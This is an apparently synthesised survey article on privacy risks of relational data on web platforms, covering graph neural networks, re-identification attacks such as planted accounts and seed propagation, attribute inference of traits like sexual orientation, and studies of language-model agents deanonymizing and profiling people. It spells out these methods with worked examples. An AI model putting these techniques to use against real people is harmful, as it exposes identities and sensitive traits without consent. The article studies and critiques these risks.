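# Privacy of relational data on web platforms: what social, citation and interaction graphs reveal about their users

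## What relational data is and how platforms expose it

Relational data describes connections between people or things, such as who follows, cites or messages whom. Web platforms routinely collect it. A social network stores friendships, an academic index stores citations, and a streaming service stores plays, from which it can compute which listeners have similar tastes. Companies use these records to rank feeds, suggest friends, choose advertisements and catch fake accounts.

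The privacy of relational data concerns what an observer can learn about a person from records of their connections, or from the machine-learning services that companies train on those records. It differs from the privacy of an ordinary database because each connection involves two parties. An observer may be able to guess the religion of someone who left that field blank from friends who filled it in, and a person who hides their friend list may still appear on their friends' lists. Remedies include consent rules, data protection law, limits on access, and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one protected record has little effect on a computation's output.

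### Three kinds of graph

Mathematicians represent relational data as a graph, a set of nodes (the people or things) joined by links (the recorded connections, also called "edges" in technical papers). A person's neighbourhood consists of the nodes they are linked to (one step away) and the nodes those are linked to (two steps away).

A friendship network is the most direct example of relational data. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the friendship graph of VK, a Russian social network. Each node is an active user, and each link records a mutual friendship and the date it began. The graph has 194 million users and 28 billion links, about 144 per user, and takes up about 225 gigabytes, so a single server can hold it in memory. Such a graph also reflects offline relationships fairly well, since *Social Structure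 of Facebook Networks* (2011) points out that most people draw their Facebook friends from people they already know.

In a citation network the nodes are papers, and each link runs from the citing paper to the one it cites. Follows on a social platform also run in one direction. Citation networks get more attention in privacy research than their sensitivity would suggest, because they are public and small enough to experiment on. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Cora, a network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citations, as one of its test sets. A successful attack on Cora uncovers facts about papers, and the same attack may work better or worse on data about people.

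A platform computes the links in a co-listening network from what its users stream, without the users declaring them. *Personalized Audiobook Recommendations at Spotify Through Graph Neural Networks* (De Nadai, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph that links two audiobooks or podcasts whenever at least one user has streamed both. The same kind of record can also produce a graph of people. *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Meta that uses no friendship data and links two users who have clicked, liked, shared or bought enough of the same items within a set number of hours.

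Four invented listeners are enough to show the procedure:

| Person | Tracks played | News podcasts (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3, 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 4 | 0 |

Linking every two people who share at least one track turns the list of plays into a graph with four links: Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe and Chloe–Dev. Dev's only neighbour is Chloe, and he is two steps from Ana and Ben. The four people need not have met. If the platform requires two shared tracks instead of one, only the Ana–Ben link remains.

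Platforms also assign each link a weight. In the Meta system, each shared item contributes the product of the two people's engagement values, and the link's weight is the natural logarithm of the sum of these products. Suppose a play counts as 1 and a like as 3, and Ana has liked track 2. The link between Ana and Ben then has weight ln(3×1 + 1×1) = ln 4, or about 1.4. The logarithm keeps very active users' links on a similar scale to everyone else's.

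Linking tracks instead of people gives a second graph from the same table. Tracks 3 and 4 are linked only because of Chloe, so a graph of things can still reflect one person's habits. Very popular items cause trouble here because they share an audience with almost everything. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snapchat's engineers dealt with this by dividing the number of viewers two videos share by the number who watched either, and keeping only the pairs above a threshold. For tracks 2 and 3 that figure is 2/3. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a more recent Snapchat system that keeps users and videos in one graph and walks two steps, from a video to a viewer and then to another video.

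### Why neighbours are informative

Connections reveal so much about people mainly because of homophily, the tendency of linked people to resemble each other. *What makes people bond?* (2016) distinguishes value homophily (similarity in attitudes and beliefs) from status homophily (similarity in traits such as age, ethnicity, religion, education and occupation).

The strength of homophily depends on the trait and the population. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011), in *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, studied all of Facebook's active users from inside the company. They found that age strongly shapes who befriends whom and that communities form along national lines, but they found no strong homophily by gender. A study of Facebook at 100 US universities, cited in *What makes people bond?*, did find strong homophily by gender, dormitory and graduation year. Guessing a trait from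 someone's friends is therefore less reliable when that trait clusters weakly in the network.

### How a graph neural network combines neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about a node by combining its data with its neighbours' data. In the simplest version, the model averages each node's values with those of its neighbours, then turns the result into prediction scores, one probability for each possible answer. Papers call these scores "posteriors".

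With the podcast hours in the table and the four links from the one-shared-track rule, Ana's new value is the average of her own 4, Ben's 2 and Chloe's 0, which is 2. Ben's is also 2, since he averages the same three numbers. Chloe, who has three neighbours, gets (0 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, and Dev stays at 0. To predict who will follow a politics show, for example, the model multiplies these values by weights tuned during training and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ana and Ben started with different habits but now get identical scores. If the model averages a second time, Dev's value rises to 0.75. Neither he nor Chloe, his only neighbour, listens to news, so the increase comes from Ana and Ben, two steps away.

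Working models refine the simple average over a node's neighbours. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) treats the graph convolutional network as the standard design. This network counts each node as its own neighbour and divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts. The models at VK and Snapchat use "attention", meaning they learn how much weight to give each neighbour. In all of these designs, linked nodes tend to end up with similar scores. Link stealing, the recovery of hidden links from a model's answers, depends on that similarity.

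LinkedIn uses a graph neural network to decide which notifications to send. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of 8.6 billion nodes, including a billion members, three billion posts and 300 million emails, with more than 100 billion links. Some links record actions, such as a member clicking on a notification, and others record fixed facts, such as a member's job title. The largest groups, totaling 77 billion links, are called affinity links and connect members to the people whose content they have engaged with. Members build up these links by reading, without inviting anyone to connect.

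Every day the LinkedIn model turns each member's surroundings in this graph into a new list of numbers. Other systems at the company, such as those that rank emails and the feed, can reuse these lists. In tests on live users, the system raised the click rate on notifications by 0.62%. The engineers acknowledge that merging data from several products could raise privacy questions, and suggest that organisations might leave out people who have not given explicit consent.

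Small gains like these are worth a great deal to platforms, which is one reason their records keep getting more detailed. Zhao and colleagues first based Snapchat's friend suggestions on a graph of friendships. When they changed the graph to link users who had recently interacted, their main business measures rose by between 5.8% and 10.8%. LinkedIn's feed uses similar interaction data, though without a GNN. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes a record for each pair of viewer and author that counts likes, comments, shares, clicks and long pauses over the last hour, day and week. Without such pairwise data, the model found 7.86% fewer of the posts it should have found, and the text of the posts could not make up the loss.

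### Routes of exposure

Most of this material stays inside the company, but outsiders can see parts of it by several routes, the simplest of which is a public list. In *Analysis of publicly disclosed information in Facebook profiles*, Farahbakhsh, Han and colleagues (2017) collected 479,000 randomly chosen profiles in 2012. The friend list was the item most often public, visible in 62.7% of profiles, while only 2.9% showed a birthday. They conclude that users saw little risk in exposing their connections. But Facebook made friend lists public by default and showed birthdays only to friends, so the gap may be due as much to the default settings as to users' judgement.

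Relational data also becomes available when companies and researchers publish graphs for others to study, usually with the names removed. He, Wen and colleagues use one graph of 11,339 Instagram users and another of 33,434 Reddit users. Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because the pattern of a person's connections can be distinctive.

Programming interfaces let other companies' software query a platform directly. Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007 and launched its Graph API, an interface to its network of connections, in 2010. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had profiled voters with data that an outside app had gathered on its users and their friends.

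Recommendations expose the result of a calculation on a list of relations, but not the list itself. According to *Fans Also Like*, a Spotify help page for musicians, Spotify chooses the related artists on a profile based on the listening habits of that artist's fans. Friend suggestions are also calculated from other people's links.

Prediction services go further, because outsiders can choose what to ask. A company that offers a trained model as an online service gives its customers black-box access, meaning they can query the model and see its answers but not its inner workings. He, Wen and colleagues cite Google Cloud's Vertex AI as a commercial example. Seeing the inner workings of a graph neural network (GNN) would often reveal the graph directly, since the model's structure tends to follow it. Most research therefore concentrates on the harder black-box case.

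Contractors may see the same predictions without querying the model. He, Jia and colleagues imagine a social network that uses a security company's tool to train a GNN that detects fake accounts, then sends the company the prediction scores it needs for debugging. The company never receives the friendship graph, but it has black-box access to a model trained on it. The researchers present this arrangement as plausible and do not document a case. They add that departments within one organisation also share such results.

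### What an observer may ask

An observer usually has auxiliary data, which is information from elsewhere that can be combined with the exposed data. Suppose the streaming service in the example published its table of plays with numbers in place of names. A colleague who knew that Chloe plays tracks 3 and 4 could pick out her row and learn how much news she listens to. In research on GNNs, auxiliary data may include the traits of the people in the graph, some of the links, or a similar dataset from another source.

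Researchers sort the possible disclosures in overlapping ways. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) covers identities, attributes and links. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) adds properties of the graph as a whole, and He, Wen and colleagues test whether a node was in a model's training data. Put as questions, these come to five:

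- Who is this? The observer puts a name to a record from which the publisher removed names, which is re-identification.
- What are they like? In attribute inference, the observer works out a trait that the person has not disclosed.
- Whom do they know? Link inference means working out whether two people have a connection.
- Was their data used? Membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in a model's training data, can be damaging in itself if everyone in that data was, for example, a patient at one clinic.
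- What is this group like? Here the observer estimates something about a whole set of people, such as how closely they are connected or how many of them share a trait.

Researchers often compare attacks by their AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random true case above a random false one. Suppose an attack that predicts links gives 0.9 to Ana–Ben and 0.4 to Chloe–Dev, which are linked, and 0.6 to Ana–Dev and 0.2 to Ben–Dev, which are not. The linked pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons between a linked and an unlinked pair, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

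AUC does not depend on how rare the true cases are, and links are very rare. VK's 194 million users make almost 19 quadrillion possible pairs, and only about one pair in a million is a friendship. An attack that caught every friendship and wrongly flagged just 1% of the other pairs would have an AUC of at least 0.99. If it tested every pair in the network, it would raise thousands of false alarms for each real link, so its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are friends, would be close to zero. Few observers would test every pair, though, and a link is much more likely between two colleagues whom an observer already suspects of being friends.

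## Identity: recognising people by the pattern of their connections

In a graph, re-identification means working out which person an unnamed node represents. Attribute inference, which means guessing an undisclosed trait, can succeed without re-identification. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) describe an observer who narrows a person down to a few nodes that all share one sensitive trait. The observer learns the trait without knowing which node represents the person.

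Finding a person's node in a published graph usually reveals more about them, because the node comes with its links and any other data the publisher attached to it. Add Health, a US survey of adolescents, mapped the sexual relationships of almost 1,000 students at one high school, and researchers published the graph without names. Anyone who found a classmate's node could count the classmate's partners and, because the graph marks gender, might learn their sexual orientation.

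A few columns of an ordinary table are often enough to identify someone. A well-known attack used zip code, birth date and gender to find the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. A graph that records only connections has no such columns, so companies and researchers long thought it safe to share.

### The argument for removing names

*Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* (Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg, 2007) sets out the reasoning behind releasing networks with the names removed, then attacks it. Researchers who study email or phone networks want to know how far apart people are in the network and how tightly they cluster, neither of which depends on who anyone is. The owner of the data therefore replaces each name with a random number and releases the links. The hope is that the result will be as harmless as a map of the social network of Mars, which would give nothing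 away even with real names because nobody on Earth knows any Martians.

The argument needs three premises:

- The harm lies in the pairing of names with nodes.
- Random numbers destroy that pairing.
- Nobody can rebuild the pairing from the links that remain.

It is fair to attribute most of the harm to the pairing of names with positions in the graph, despite the shared-trait case above. Replacing names with random numbers destroys that pairing, but people can rebuild it because they know things about the network from outside and may well have accounts in it themselves. Their knowledge is useful because most positions in a graph do not look alike. Backstrom and colleagues found that most people in real networks already belong to a small group whose pattern of links occurs nowhere else. Removing names leaves all of those patterns intact, since it is meant to preserve the graph's structure.

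### Planting a pattern before the release

The attack of Backstrom and colleagues begins before the network's owner publishes any data. The attacker opens a handful of new accounts and links each one to the next, which makes the group easier to trace later. For every other pair of new accounts, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to link them. The attacker then links the new accounts to the people they want to spy on, giving each target a different combination of accounts. On an email service, sending a message is enough to create a link.

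Once the owner releases the graph, the attacker searches it for the planted pattern to find the fake accounts. The attacker then identifies each target by its combination of links to those accounts, and can see whether any two targets are linked.

The attack works because even a fairly small random pattern of connections is very unlikely to occur elsewhere in the network by chance. With k planted accounts there are (k−1)(k−2)/2 coin tosses, so another sequence of k nodes matches them all with a probability of at most 1 in 2^((k−1)(k−2)/2). A network of n people contains at most n^k such sequences. As k increases, the probability shrinks faster than the number of sequences grows. In a network of 4.4 million people, the expected number of false matches drops below one in a million at 48 accounts.

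That is a worst-case figure. In experiments on a real network of 4.4 million nodes, seven planted accounts were enough, partly because the attacker also knows how many links each of them has in total. With those seven, the attacker could identify 70 targets on average and tell whether a link existed between each of the 2,415 pairs of targets.

A passive version of the attack requires no fake accounts. A few friends wait for the graph to be released, work out together how they are connected, and look for themselves in it. The vast majority of users can do this with a small group of friends. The group learns only about people its members are already linked to, but it leaves nothing for the operator to detect.

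Backstrom and colleagues thought an operator would find it very difficult to detect the planted accounts. Narayanan and Shmatikov disagreed, since real users have little reason to link back to strangers. In a crawl of the blogging site LiveJournal, with 5.3 million nodes, they looked for groups of seven that formed a chain of the planted sort and received no links from outside. They found none, so a planted group that nobody linked back to would stand out. They also noted that many networks disclose only mutual links, in which case a fake account's links would never appear in the release. They concluded that planting accounts could help an attacker get started but would not work on a large scale.

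### Spreading from a few known people

Their own method needs no planted accounts. It uses the anonymised graph and a second graph with names, which must include some of the same people but can record a different kind of relationship. The attacker first identifies a few people, called seeds, in both graphs, then uses them to recognise their neighbours, and uses those neighbours to recognise others in turn.

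An attacker can find seeds with little prior knowledge. Suppose the attacker knows that four people are all linked to one another, and roughly how many links each has and how many neighbours each pair shares. A program can search the anonymised graph for groups of four that fit, and accept a match if it is the only one.

An example with the invented listeners Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev illustrates the spreading stage. A fifth listener, Eva, shares new tracks with Ben and with Dev. The streaming service publishes its graph of shared listening with numbers in place of names, and the links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4, 2–5 and 4–5. On a photo site, the same five people have public links under their own names: Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev and Dev–Eva. The attacker already knows that Ana is 1 and Ben is 2, and wants to find Chloe's number.

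Chloe is linked to both Ana and Ben on the photo site, so the attacker looks for a numbered node linked to both 1 and 2. Simply counting these links would favour nodes that have many links, so the method divides the count by the square root of the candidate's total number of links.

| Candidate | Links to 1 and 2 | Total links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2/√3 = 1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
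| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |

Number 3 has the best score, but the method accepts it only if it stands out from the others. To check this, the attacker divides the gap between the best two scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, which gives 0.45/0.48, or 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, number 3 passes. The attacker then runs the calculation in reverse, from number 3 to the named people, and keeps the match because Chloe scores highest there too.

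At the start, the attacker could not place Dev because none of his neighbours had been identified. Now one of them, Chloe, has been identified as number 3. Number 4 has a link to 3 and number 5 does not, so Dev is 4 and Eva is 5. The attack works even though Ben and Eva are linked on the streaming service but not on the photo site.

On real networks, the program scores incoming and outgoing links separately and adds the two scores. It also rechecks earlier matches as it finds new ones, since the first matches rest on little evidence and are more often wrong.

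Whether the process spreads through the whole graph depends sharply on the number of seeds. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this with pairs of overlapping graphs, each with more than 100,000 nodes, cut from one real network. With too few seeds, the process stopped after at most a few dozen correct matches. Somewhere between 15 and 45 seeds, it began to spread through the whole graph, and adding more seeds made little difference to the final share of people recognised. They warn that the exact range depends on the network. An attacker does not need to know it in advance and can keep collecting seeds until the process spreads.

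### The Twitter and Flickr test

For their main experiment, the two researchers used a crawl of Twitter with 224,000 nodes as the anonymous graph and a crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr with 3.3 million nodes as the named one. To check the results, they matched usernames, names and locations and found about 27,000 people who were on both sites. Fewer than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites.

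Starting from 150 seeds, the program identified 30.8% of the verified shared users correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and gave no answer for 57%. These figures are the source of the often-quoted result that a third of users were recognisable with a 12% error rate. That rate is a share of all the verified users, including those left unnamed. The program misidentified about 28% of the users it named.

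The researchers also weighted the percentages towards people with many links, because abandoned accounts with no links would otherwise lower any method's score. The percentages therefore do not mean that the program recognised a third of individuals. The seeds came from the verified matches, so this experiment did not test whether an attacker could find them. The researchers tested that step separately, on LiveJournal.

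In 41% of the wrong answers, the program chose a node directly linked to the right one, and in 55% it chose someone who reported the same country or US state. Someone investigating a particular person could probably correct many of these mistakes by hand.

Several researchers had already proposed disguising the structure itself. Most of these schemes add or remove links until each person's surroundings look the same as those of at least k−1 others, a property called k-anonymity. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that one such scheme had to add 6% more links even in a network with an average of four links per person, about a tenth of the average in real social networks. k-anonymity is also easy to satisfy without protecting anyone, for example by publishing k identical copies of the graph. Random noise was not a much better defence. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted links at random from both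 graphs, the program recognised fewer people, but recognition still spread.

### Recognising people weeks later

Owners of interaction data sometimes give people new random identifiers at intervals to prevent anyone from following a person from one period to the next. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could still be identified by their habits. They used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 customers of a mobile phone company. They assumed an attacker who has one week of records about a known person and tries to find that person in an anonymous dataset from an earlier period.

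The method uses a graph neural network to turn each person's week of interactions into a numerical profile. Each training example contains two weeks from one person and one week from someone else. Training penalises the network unless the two profiles from the same person are closer together than the profiles from different people, by at least a set margin. To identify a target, the attacker picks the person in the anonymous dataset whose profile is nearest to the target's.

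With a gap of one week, the results depended heavily on how much of the neighbourhood the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees | Right person ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own interactions (one step) | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Also those of their contacts (two steps) | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |

Guessing at random would succeed about once in 44,000 attempts. Adding a third step raised the top score only slightly, to 56.7%. After 20 weeks, the two-step version still identified 24% of people. In a smaller test on Bluetooth contact records for more than 500 people, the one-step version was right 26% of the time.

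These figures reflect more than the pattern of connections, because the profiles also include how often and when people call or text, and how long they talk. The result is more relevant to privacy because real phone records contain the same details, but it does not show that the graph alone would identify people as well. Creţu and colleagues conclude that such records would probably not count as anonymous under European data protection law.

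### Citations and blind review

A paper's reference list is also a neighbourhood in the citation graph. In double-blind peer review, journals and conferences hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other, but they cannot hide the references, because reviewers need to check them.

In *The Myth of the Double-Blind Review?*, Hill and Provost (2003) tried to identify who wrote papers in a large archive, using only the citations. Their best method relied on authors' habit of citing themselves and gave most weight to the citations that best distinguish one author from another. It was right 40–45% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% for the most prolific 10% of authors and to 85% for those with at least 100 earlier papers.

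In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to identify a paper's author from its text and the author names in its bibliography. The network attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in sets with as many as 2,000 possible authors. This accuracy cannot be credited to citations alone, because the network also used the text. The task was also easier than a real reviewer's, because the true author was always among the candidates and had other papers for the network to learn from.

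Blind review is meant partly to stop reviewers from favouring famous authors, but famous authors are the easiest to recognise from their self-citations. The method works poorly on newcomers, who have no earlier papers to cite. Blind review still has some value, since a reviewer who doesn't try to identify an author may never learn the name, and a guess that is wrong more than half the time leaves room for doubt. But it depends on reviewers choosing not to look. Leaving self-citations out of the submitted version would remove the best clue, but it would also make it harder to see what the paper adds to earlier work.

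### What language-model agents changed

All these attacks start from data already structured as a graph or a list. Most of what people leave online is ordinary writing, and until recently it took hours of skilled work to link an anonymous account to a real person from that writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this work.

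One experiment used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their user pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 67% of them correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, from a set that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details partly redacted. The agent proposed names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they had no answer key.

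Larger tests used a fixed pool of candidates and a four-step system. A model extracts facts about a person from their posts, a search program shortlists the most similar candidates, a stronger model picks one or none, and the system gives an answer only if its confidence score is high enough. The test set was 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners were among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the owners. An older method, which compared people on 332 listed attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

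Very little of this came from connections, since the system works from text and uses no graph of friends or followers. The summaries given to the agent did keep the names of people the user had mentioned. A colleague's name can be a strong clue, but the researchers did not measure how much these names helped.

Another of their tests allows a rough comparison between text and connections. They split the comment histories of Reddit users into two parts, a year apart, and tried to match 5,000 of the earlier parts to the right ones among 10,000 later parts. The older method used only the list of communities each person had posted in, a simple kind of relational data, and matched almost nobody at 90% precision. The language models used the comments and matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. But a list of communities is much less distinctive than a list of friends, so the test does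 not show that text generally identifies people better than connections do.

Shared items did matter in a further test that matched people by the films they had discussed in different Reddit communities. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users with one film in common between their two sets of posts, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

AI agents can work in the opposite direction, from a known person to that person's connections. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. It matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. One volunteer was surprised that the agent had connected her to her father, since neither had ever publicly mentioned being related. For another, it assembled the dates of two relationships and found that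 they overlapped.

According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the comparison covered seven volunteers and 88 questions. Three investigators averaged 55% and cost $284 each time, while the agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. The agent also found an anonymous account that one volunteer had used for years, which is re-identification in the strict sense.

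The agent's mistakes also involved connections. It mistook a family cat's Facebook account for that of a volunteer's sister. Of the 89 volunteers who read the full dossier on themselves, 97% found at least one error. The researchers also had one volunteer plant false clues, including a note in a paper's acknowledgements thanking an invented girlfriend. The agent spent 5% more of its budget checking on her, and its dossier described the volunteer as deliberately obscuring the trail.

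### How much an attacker needs to know

The usual objection to this research is that the attacks work only with auxiliary data that few people have, and it has considerable merit. Creţu and colleagues' attacker needs a week of records for the target and all of the target's contacts to recognise half of the phone customers. A phone company or a police force might have these, but a jealous ex-partner almost certainly would not. With the target's records alone, the success rate drops to about 15%. The Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' tests had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to stay hidden.

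Most of the experiments also assume that the target is in the data. Lermen and colleagues checked what happens without this assumption, using a simpler version of their system on the Reddit histories. They estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, the system would find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

People can also be identified from imperfect data. The Twitter and Flickr graphs had few relationships in common, and the phone records came from different weeks. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* reports a similar result for web browsing. For 90% of people, a fingerprint of length 15 built from their first five hours of browsing was the same as one built from the next five.

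A named graph is not especially hard to get. Narayanan and Shmatikov mention crawling the public parts of a site, running an app that collects its users' connections, and making a deal with another platform. For seeds, an attacker with an account on the network can start with their own friends, or pay a few users for information about their friends. Platforms can close some of these routes. Soon after the crawl for the 2009 study, Twitter limited automated access so tightly that the researchers thought another crawl infeasible.

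The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker is an outsider who wants to name everyone in a graph. It is much weaker when the attacker is a colleague or relative who wants to find one person and already knows many of that person's friends, or a company with its own named graph. Restrictions on one platform don't affect data held elsewhere, and if better auxiliary data appears years later, the owner of a graph cannot withdraw the copies other people already have.

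## Traits: what a person's connections say about them

An observer may know who someone is but not know their religion, sexual orientation or some other trait. Attribute inference from connections estimates the trait from what other people have disclosed. The observer needs a list of the person's links and the trait in question for at least some of the people they are linked to, but doesn't need a company's trained model.

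### Turning friends into a probability

Suppose that 10% of people have some trait, that everyone has the same number of friends, and that on average 40% of the friends of people with the trait (holders) also have it. Holders' friend lists then contain 10% of all entries, and 60% of those entries are non-holders, which is 6% of the total. Each of these friendships also appears on the non-holder's list, so another 6% of all entries are holders on non-holders' lists. Non-holders' lists contain 90% of all entries, so on average 6/90, or 6.7%, of a non-holder's friends have the trait.

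Now take someone with ten friends, four of whom have the trait. Under Bayes' rule, the observer starts with the odds in the whole population, which are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Each friend who has the trait multiplies those odds by 40/6.7, or 6. Each friend who lacks it multiplies them by 60/93.3, or 0.643. The result is

1/9 × 6⁴ × 0.643⁶ ≈ 10.2

Odds of 10.2 to 1 are a probability of about 91%. The answer changes quickly with the number of friends who have the trait:

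| Friends with the trait, out of ten | Probability that the person has it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that once we know whether the person has the trait, one friend's trait gives no further clue to another's. But real friends come in clusters. If the trait is a religion and the four friends who hold it are one family living next door, the observer learns little more from them than from one of them. Counting them as two pieces of evidence instead of four lowers the probability to 22%, and counting them as one lowers it to 4.5%, which is below the starting figure.

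Two other things can make this calculation inaccurate. The 40% and 6.7% are averages, and in a town where the trait is common, even people without it will have many friends who have it. Friends also choose what to disclose, and if those with the trait tend to hide it, the observer will count too few of them.

### Sexual orientation at MIT

In *Gaydar*, Jernigan and Mistree (2009) tested whether Facebook friendships could reveal sexual orientation, as a project for a class on ethics and law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analysed 4,080 profiles from the MIT network and calculated the percentage of each person's friends who described themselves as gay men. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn that percentage into a probability that the person was gay. According to the blog FlowingData's summary of the paper, gay men had about seven times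 as many gay friends as straight men did, and the students reported strong predictive power.

The numbers behind this are small. ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009) reports that, of the men who stated an orientation, 1,544 were straight, 21 were bisexual and 33 were gay. The students then ran their program on 947 men who had not stated one, but could not scientifically verify its predictions. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since guessing that every man was straight would have been correct for about 97% of the men who stated an orientation.

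The 33 men were also open about being gay on Facebook, and a man who hides it may well have fewer openly gay friends. A formula fitted to openly gay men could therefore do worse on men who hide it, whose privacy is at stake. Later work has done little to settle this. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal* (2018), a systematic review, found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from online data, and only two of those used network data.

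### Looking for the whole group

Counting friends ignores most of the graph. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) instead looked for tightly connected groups, starting from a few people known to share a trait. Their method adds one person at a time and scores the group after each addition. The score is the share of the group's links that stay inside it, minus the share expected if links were random.

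The photo site with five invented users has the links Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev and Dev–Eva. Suppose Ana and Ben list the same school, and the observer wants to know who else went there.

| Group | Links inside | Links leading out | Share inside | Expected share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
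| Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.03 |

The expected share in the first row is 3/7, because three links touch Ana or Ben and four touch somebody outside the group. Adding Chloe raises the score more than adding Dev or Eva would. After that, adding anyone else lowers it, so the method stops and infers that Chloe went to the school and Dev and Eva did not.

The researchers tested this on Facebook data from Rice University in Texas, taking students' details from the university directory. The data covered 1,220 undergraduates and 43,208 links between them. Given a fifth of the members of one residential college, the method found more than 80% of the other members, and over 95% of the people it named were right. It could also recover the year students started. It could not recover their majors, because Rice undergraduates take courses in many departments and often choose a major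 late, so students with the same major do not form groups.

The paper's best-known claim is that when 20% of users reveal a trait, the rest can be inferred with over 80% accuracy. The test measured accuracy with normalised mutual information, which scores how well two ways of dividing people into groups agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 80% is therefore not the percentage of students whose trait the method got right.

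Results were weaker outside the university. Among 63,731 users in the New Orleans network, the researchers formed 7,203 groups of at least 15 people who listed the same thing on their profiles. Only 92 of these groups were clearly more connected internally than chance would produce. Even in those, when given a quarter of the members, the method found about 75% of the rest, with a precision of 35%. The true precision was probably higher, because the researchers counted anyone the method picked who had left the field blank as a mistake.

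The privacy risk depends on which traits friends tend to share. In New Orleans, two friends were 53 times as likely to share a high school as they would have been if schools were scattered at random, and 1.86 times as likely to share political views. Schools and colleges bring people together, and Rice assigns students to its colleges at random, so the friendships there come from the place. Political views are more sensitive, but friends revealed much less about them.

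Group memberships can also reveal users' traits. Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To join or not to join*, inferred what users had hidden on private profiles from their friends and the groups they had joined, which sites often leave visible. Mislove and colleagues note that the most successful of these methods relied on group memberships.

### Friends of friends

A user's friends reveal little about some traits, such as gender. Ugander and colleagues found no strong homophily by gender on Facebook as a whole. It may still be possible to infer a user's gender from friends of friends.

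In a hypothetical network with equal numbers of men and women, half of the users, whatever their own gender, choose women for 80% of their friends, and the other half choose men for 80% of theirs. Knowing that Chloe is a woman then doesn't help predict the gender of her friend Ana. But if Chloe has five other friends and four of them are women, she is almost certainly (98%) someone who mostly befriends women, so the probability that Ana is a woman is about 79%. The evidence about Ana comes from Chloe's other friends, whom Ana may never have met.

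Altenburger and Ugander (2018) used the term monophily for the strong preference some people have for friends of one kind, which may be unrelated to their own traits. They showed that monophily can make friends of friends alike even where friends are not. This weakens the common advice, given by Mislove and colleagues, that people should hide their friend lists as well as their traits, because a person cannot hide their friends' lists.

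### People who never joined

People who don't use a platform have no privacy settings on it, but the platform can still get information about them when its members upload their phone or email contacts. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) showed that these contacts, combined with the friendships between members, were enough to predict whether two non-members who knew the same member also knew each other.

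Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested whether the same is true of traits. Guesses about people who left no data are difficult to check, so he used the Internet Archive's copies of public pages from Friendster, a defunct social network. He treated users who had not yet joined by a given date as non-users and predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status from the members who already knew them. He then compared the predictions with the profiles they created later.

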